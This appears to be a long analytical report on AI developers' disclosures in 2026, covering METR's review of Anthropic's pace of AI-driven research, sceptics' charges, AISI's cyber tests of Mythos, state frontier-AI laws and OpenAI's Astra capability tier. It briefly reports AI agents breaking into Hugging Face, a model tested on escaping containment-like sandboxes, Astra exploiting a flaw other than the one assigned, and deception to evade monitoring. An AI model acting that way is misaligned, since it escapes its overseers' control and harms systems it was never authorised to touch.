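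Outsiders could not have worked this out from released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out.

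METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version that Anthropic gave it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A public summary that gave only the level of risk would have left out the finding about the threshold.

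METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. According to Mowshowitz, the full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and even the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, but it couldn't overrule the company. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster, but the public can't check whether each redaction fits that description.

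METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal for questions this important. A trusted summary works well when any competent person who saw the evidence would reach the same conclusion, as with the missing survey answer. But when experts disagree, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team did, readers need to see the evidence to know which of them to believe.

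METR has some protection against pressure because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it needs their goodwill to see internal data. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had conflicting interests in how the findings came across, since rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation but would have liked fewer redactions. He endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials read the full report without publishing it.

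### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree about the pace

In September, Anthropic had said that it saw no sustained doubling. METR's "around twice" seems to contradict this, but the published figures measure several different things:

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest unreleased models |
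| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, with those models |
| About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR | Overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, from all causes |
| About 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic staff | How much more productive users of the best internal model felt |

The first two figures are comparable. According to Infobae, METR says its number is higher because it includes newer models. The staff polls measure something else, since one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

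METR's headline figure is for the total pace of progress, whatever the cause. If that pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. A company could then truthfully deny that AI had doubled its rate of progress, while METR truthfully reported that the rate had doubled. METR's estimate is also for October and uses a model whose training finished in September or October, so the doubling might be too recent to count as "sustained". Even for the total pace, the range METR considers plausible extends well below two. The two statements therefore conflict only if Anthropic meant the total pace, and even then only slightly.

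They could still lead to different decisions. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared its report with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. To settle whether it has crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to specify in that analysis whether the threshold counts all progress or only the part due to AI, and how long a doubling has to last.

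## The case for discounting what companies say about themselves

While Anthropic was deciding how much of METR's report the public could read, it was also preparing to sell shares. Sceptics think this kind of conflict of interest affects nearly everything companies publish about their own models. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. When it announces a pause, it is telling them and regulators that it is responsible. If it then asks for safety laws, it may get rules that it can afford to follow and a smaller competitor can't. The statements might all be true, but a company that wasn't worried would also have good reasons to make them.

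Distrust of this kind is common. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) calls it the critical barrier to oversight of the industry and says it extends to safety advocates from inside the companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a precedent from outside AI, Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

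### What the sceptics allege

Tech Trenches argues mostly from the timing of essays by Anthropic's leaders, though its writer says, "I cannot prove anyone timed them, and I do not need to." In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI that builds itself, three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after the shares began trading.

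The dates are weaker evidence than they look. The blog lists four Anthropic product launches or financing events between the two essays. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have been just as close to one.

Other critics allege regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that if rules apply only to labs with large legal teams, those labs will write the rules and shut everyone else out. He called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government testing, an on-site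 evaluator and a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei's rules would cover only labs at or near the frontier, so most startups would never face these costs, but the few that try to catch up would.

*Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, a Tribune opinion piece about the September essay, makes a different charge, that his proposals may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. A company could have both motives, since a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws would protect it from tougher rules and still burden challengers. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been pitching a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states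 should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The blog's writer trusts the draft more than the essay, because Anthropic wrote the draft for congressional staff and the public saw it only through a leak.

Some critics suspect that companies use pauses to hide a shortage of money or computing power. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, one forum commenter hypothesized that it gave the company an excuse for disappointing its investors, who might forgive caution more readily than incompetence. Others replied that the disappointing results came before the pause, and that halting the training of an unreleased model doesn't reduce current revenue. A shortage of chips is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't see how a company divides its computing power. A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay, which runs into January, because the company raised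 about $107 billion in November, counting a private placement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. However, it had decided on the delay before that money arrived.

Amodei agrees that a reputation for responsibility benefits a company. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He offers this as a reason to expect good practices to spread, but it also means that a company that pauses can recover some of what it loses by pausing.

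There is some evidence against the idea that companies raise their value by sounding alarmed about AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, which cites The Information, some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings. They would have had little reason to object if the warnings reliably raised the company's value. Anthropic's published estimate of how fast its models were improving was also slightly lower than METR's, which would be odd if the company were trying to make its models sound as powerful as possible.

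### The costly-signal test

Motives are hard to prove, so it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where a government may need to convince a rival that its intentions are peaceful. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions "for which the sender will pay a price" if they back down or fail to deliver. The penalty can be political, reputational or monetary.

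An AI company's statement is evidence of good intent to the extent that an insincere company would lose too much by making it. Suppose a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If nine in ten sincere companies and six in ten insincere ones would announce a pause, the announcement should raise the reader's confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If companies would lose so much by pausing that only one in ten insincere ones would announce it, confidence should rise to 90%. The relevant loss is what remains after subtracting the company's gains in recruits, customers and goodwill.

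CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs: taking on a commitment that the company will have to keep paying for.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

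One case study in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* looked at how companies released large language models. Anthropic had held back Claude until a competitor had a similar product, and the case study treated that early decision as an installment cost. CSET also warns in its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

A company's commitment is credible only if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026. Nine months later, it completed the largest initial public offering on record. Backing down may have damaged its reputation among safety researchers, but it didn't keep investors away, so new pledges that carry no penalty beyond harm to reputation deserve less weight.

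### The costs companies say they have paid

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic's competitors weren't waiting for it. But a delay in pretraining doesn't reduce sales until the finished model would have gone on sale, and outsiders don't know that date. Meanwhile, Anthropic's existing products were selling well. One analyst estimated that its annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

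Holding back a finished model is better evidence. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Customers can confirm that a model isn't on sale, but not that it was otherwise ready. The Mythos delay earlier in the year is stronger evidence, because Anthropic's staff were using the model from February and outsiders tested it in April. Amodei says the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. Outsiders can check much of that wait, but they must rely on his word for how much lead was lost. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

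Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. According to Mynavi News, dozens of technical staff, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, had moved to safety and related work by the end of November, and the company was moving more than 100 others. Moving pretraining staff is a smaller sacrifice while pretraining is on hold, because they have less to do. Even a company that cared only about profit would spend heavily to prevent theft of its model weights, so staff moved to alignment are better evidence of sincerity than staff moved to security. The published numbers don't separate the two. Outsiders can't confirm the moves, but an evaluator inside the company could.

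OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much inference compute as the models they monitor. This spending continues for as long as the monitors run, and it grows as OpenAI runs more agents. But outsiders can't check the percentage, and they can't convert it to dollars without knowing how much of OpenAI's compute is monitored. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pay for monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, since another break-in could cost it much more than the monitoring does.

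An insincere company could claim to have made any of these sacrifices without making them. Anthropic's training delay is a partial exception because the company also disclosed it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

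### What investors made of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. They were up about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and 15.9% at the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading, after an offer price of $83 |
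| 25 November | $73.85 at the day's lowest | Slump after a sell-off in technology shares |
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | Last session before the essay |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | Essay published; MSCI adds the shares to its indexes |
| 3 December | $122.18, a record | Rally continues |

The blog's writer concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", but concedes that he can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused. The shares were already recovering. Zoller (2026), in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus*, reported that they were up 3.75% at $85.90 before trading opened on 27 November, which implies that they gained about 11% by that day's close. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a six-session rally up to 3 December, so the rally began before the essay.

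The index change is another complication. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic as of the close on 30 November, so funds tracking those indexes had to buy the shares. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that purchases by funds tracking various indexes could exceed $19 billion in the first month. Buying near the close might explain why the gain roughly doubled after the morning. But as AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) points out, investors usually know about such purchases in advance, so the price may already reflect them.

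Even without these complications, the rise wouldn't show what investors thought the delay would cost, because they could read about the delay in the prospectus from 26 October, more than three weeks before the shares began trading.

Other companies' share prices are more informative. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day after a passage in the essay drew attention. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, for security, and that Claude had sped up the work. If that passage caused the falls, investors read an essay about slowing down and traded on what they learned about Claude's abilities. That would fit the sceptics' view well, whether or not Amodei intended it.

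### What independent tests confirmed

Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser, and was too dangerous to release publicly. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares this with OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a model it had released in full by the end of 2019.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview and could test it. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI's job was to find out whether the model was a real step up in hacking ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

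The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

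Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI said both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that trend. So by May, Anthropic wasn't the only company with a model of this kind.

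AISI's first results only partly support Anthropic's claims, though Willison (2026), an independent software developer, read them as backing those claims up. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI also used practice targets, so it didn't check Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws in real operating systems and browsers.

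AISI's findings are still strong evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger. They don't show that Anthropic was right to withhold the model or that it handled the model carefully. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The findings also don't rule out a commercial motive, since a claim confirmed by a government body makes a better advertisement than an unchecked one. But Anthropic's motive no longer matters much to someone defending a small, poorly protected network, because AISI's advice to install security updates and restrict access is sound even if Anthropic announced the model to impress investors.

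## The case for disclosure fixed by law

AISI could check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it early access to the model. People who want disclosure fixed by law don't think outsiders should depend on a company's goodwill for such access. When disclosure is voluntary, each developer chooses its wording, timing and omissions, so the public record will stay uneven even if every statement in it is true. These advocates want statutes to set what companies must disclose and by when, with penalties for those that don't comply.

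In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends that state's law, contains almost the same finding. Amodei wrote in June 2025 that companies might have less incentive to disclose as their models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in his November 2026 essay he argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

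### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", the developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which can go in a system card. The act sets no capability thresholds of its own, so OpenAI can keep its High and Critical thresholds and Anthropic can keep CB-1 and CB-2.

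A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and they could arrive too late to be much use. On a three-month schedule, a company that sent one just before 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, would not have to send another until late May, weeks after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

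Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis. The classifier lapse and the deleted jobs in Anthropic's August report don't seem to meet the definition, so Anthropic disclosed more to the public than this part of the law would have required it to report to the state.

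New York's RAISE Act imposes largely the same duties as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies get 72 hours to report an incident, and they need the regulator's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. To develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. The regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, decides what else the statement must contain.

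Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports, which go to both an emergency management agency and the attorney general, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The act's main innovation is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. An earlier version of California's bill would have required such audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the final act doesn't. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois framework and audit duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. The firm thinks the three state laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

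The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. A signatory sends the AI Office its framework and, by the time it puts a model on the market, a report on that model's risks. It must publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. According to the IAPS guide to internal-use reporting, the code, like the California and New York laws, requires both plans and risk reports covering internal use.

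| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Framework; risk summaries with each release | Framework; risk summaries with each release | Framework; risk summaries with each release; audit summary | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
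| Internal models | In the framework; confidential summaries, normally quarterly | In the framework; confidential summaries, normally quarterly | In the framework | In plans and reports to the AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
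| Misleading statements | Forbidden, with a good-faith exception | Forbidden, with a good-faith exception | Forbidden | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to report a pause or resumption | None | None in the act; the regulator might add one | None in lawyers' summaries of the act | None specific to pauses |

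The Illinois penalties and the audit summary come from an overview by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the framework's coverage of internal use, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the penalties for false or misleading statements.

### Pauses and misleading statements

OpenAI disclosed its two-week August halt to RL, but SB 53 did not require it to tell anyone. The confidential summaries cover risk assessments of internal use, and a company could stop and restart a training run without a new one. A two-week halt could also begin and end between two summaries.

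The law has more force once a company makes an announcement. The California Legislature barred developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A company that announced a safety pause and secretly kept training would probably break this rule. But a company could truthfully announce a pause and restart a month later without telling anyone, so readers might go on believing that the run had stopped. The rule also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

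Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for not following its own framework, so a rule like OpenAI's halt at the Critical tier can make a pause a legal duty. However, the developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, so the public might not learn of a weaker promise for up to a month.

Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and an attorney general who can't see inside the company may need an employee to report that a statement is false. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that a paused training run has restarted might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

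The penalties are also small for companies of this size. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of about $81 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every six and a half minutes. California's legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million. New York's original act allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, before the amendments cut the maximum to $3 million. The EU's maximum would be about $2.4 billion for a company with $81 billion in annual turnover.

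### Why a share prospectus is different

A prospectus exposes a company to much larger claims, but the law governing it protects investors. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, so a false statement that cost buyers 1% of what they paid would have caused $813 million in losses.

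A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A delay to a company's next main model could easily pass that test, and Anthropic disclosed its delay in the prospectus. A short halt to one RL run might not pass, even if safety researchers wanted to know about it. A six-week delay could matter a great deal to investors in Anthropic but much less to investors in Alphabet, Google's parent, because AI models are only part of Alphabet's business. A company that hasn't offered shares to the public doesn't have to publish a prospectus.

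Risk warnings in a prospectus can also be very general. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Such a warning may help the company if a later pause disappoints shareholders, but no one can learn from it which training run has stopped.

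The state AI laws protect people other than investors. California and New York both exclude losses in share value when counting the damage from an AI incident. A hospital worried about cyberattacks would therefore learn more from a good incident report than from a prospectus, unless the same event also threatened the developer's profits.

### What Amodei, OpenAI and the White House proposed

Anthropic asked legislators for more over the course of 2026. In January, Amodei wrote that transparency legislation was the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, the company wanted developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the findings and answer to an agency that could act on them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers describe their security in general terms to the public and give an agency the details on request. This would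 put the division between public summaries and private detail into law.

Amodei's November essay set out five principles for federal legislation, which Mynavi News summarises. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model and when it starts to use the model internally, as well as before release. It would have to publish serious incidents that its models cause.
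- Testing and auditing: a government agency or licensed third party would test the models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators: every company covered would have to host them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The agency could extend the wait.
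- Pacing: the authorities could block training or deployment if a model passed a given capability level without matching safeguards.

Only the rule on serious incidents would clearly give the public new information. But a regulator enforcing the whole plan could learn when each major training run began, because a risk assessment would be due, and would need to know when the finished model was first used to improve a successor. Anthropic's pretraining delay would probably appear in the regulator's files, but a halt in the middle of a run might not, because it wouldn't trigger a new assessment.

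Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar responded, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do that. Better disclosure would not satisfy them, because they object to companies building such systems at all.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they promised to regularly publish results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would be better than occasional test scores, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The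 statement also didn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A law could require every developer to calculate perplexity the same way, which OpenAI can't do on its own.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has no legal force. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor and a committee could help a company's directors understand its risks better, but the public would benefit only if the company or its auditor published something. Amodei welcomed the accord, but his warning about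 a single company backing out applies to it as much as to any other voluntary promise.

### One framework for the law and another for use

Mowshowitz doubts that legal duties will make companies reveal what they really do. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as evidence that the company will submit one document for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to. OpenAI also published its Frontier Governance Framework separately from its Preparedness Framework.

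A company may have good reasons to keep two documents, since a legal filing has to use the law's categories and the company may want more detail or different terms in its own policy. But if the state can penalise the company only for breaking the legal framework, the company has a reason to put easy promises there and keep the ambitious ones in a policy it can drop freely. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account and examines what they commit each company to do.

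Supporters of legislation can reply that California's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to use a safeguard that it wasn't using, it could face a penalty even though the policy isn't its legal framework. This reply is good for claims about the present but weaker for promises, since a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind may not have made a false statement.

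Illinois's audits will solve only part of the problem, because the auditor checks compliance with the legal framework, so a company could do well in the audit just because the framework is easy to meet. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, though he thinks embedded evaluators might help. Legislators could address this by requiring companies to file the policy their staff actually follow and to let an evaluator inside the company compare the filed policy with what staff do.

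### Rules that date and rules that favour large companies

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) argued against fixing detailed rules too early, because many AI risks are still poorly understood and the rules could be badly designed. He preferred that companies adopt imperfect commitments quickly and revise them often, and that policymakers encourage this. Lawfare similarly warned that the definitions in many bills may not fit future models.

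This could quickly become a problem in Illinois, where framework and audit duties begin about a year and a half after the law passed. If AI's cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they would double more than three times in that period. A fixed computing threshold could also miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. California's legislators anticipated this when they wrote that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

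These laws have ways to adapt. Large developers must review their frameworks every year. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend yearly whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers, though the Legislature would have to act on its advice. New York gave its regulator broad power to make rules, which is faster than legislating but leaves more to the regulator's judgement. Amodei's plan would have an agency set the capability thresholds for the same reason. Some disclosure rules would go out of date slowly anyway. A notice that gives the model, the stage of training and the dates of a pause would be useful however capable the model was.

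The other worry is that rules help the companies that can best afford to comply. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering". According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok responds that companies usually gain this kind of influence slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public and people are largely wary of the industry. Anthropic had been promoting its draft bill in private before it leaked, which weakens his reply somewhat.

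The revenue threshold is a better answer for the state laws. In California and New York, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue doesn't have to publish a framework or send summaries of its internal risks to the state. It still has to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements, and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as the model's intended uses. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its regulator.

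However, a well-funded startup could train one of the world's most capable models before it had much revenue, and would escape most of these duties. New York originally defined a large developer by computing power, but the amendments replaced that measure with revenue. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed thresholds based on both revenue and spending, which would be more likely to cover such a startup while still exempting most small companies.

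## How much a class label tells an outsider

The state laws leave capability thresholds to the companies, so a reader has to work out what "Critical" or "Mythos-class" means from the company's own documents. The wording can also change within weeks, even for a single model, as it did for OpenAI's Astra.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording on Astra and the Critical cyber tier | Evidence published with it |
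|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Mention of internal tests and expert assessments, without scores |
| 18 August | "may meet" | No new test results |
| 1 September | "meets" | A benchmark score, two zero-days found during testing, and attacks on a browser and an operating system |
| 3 September | "meets" | A system card with six automated tests, details of the expert-led attacks and an outside tester's results |

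OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, says that the company concluded the night before, after a few days of testing, that it could not rule out Critical capability. "Cannot rule out" would fit whether OpenAI thought Critical capability was 5% or 95% likely. Readers could learn more from the post's comparison with earlier models. OpenAI had rated those models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, so the new tests had evidently shown something different.

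The change in wording to "may meet" probably doesn't mean that the evidence grew between 7 and 18 August. In its 18 August post, OpenAI said that on 7 August it "determined that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities", so the company apparently used two phrases for the same judgement.

OpenAI gave evidence for the change to "meets" on 1 September. It reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on that test, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. CNA reported that day that the officials described Astra as "significantly more capable" than Sol, a phrase that doesn't specify how large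 the difference was.

### The tests behind the Critical tier

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supplies the scale. These are some of its comparisons with Sol:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% | OpenAI |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software similar to OpenAI's own containment systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | OpenAI |
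| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | Irregular, an outside security lab |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Irregular |

The perfect ExploitBench score is weaker evidence than it looks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead gained access by exploiting a different published flaw that it recalled.

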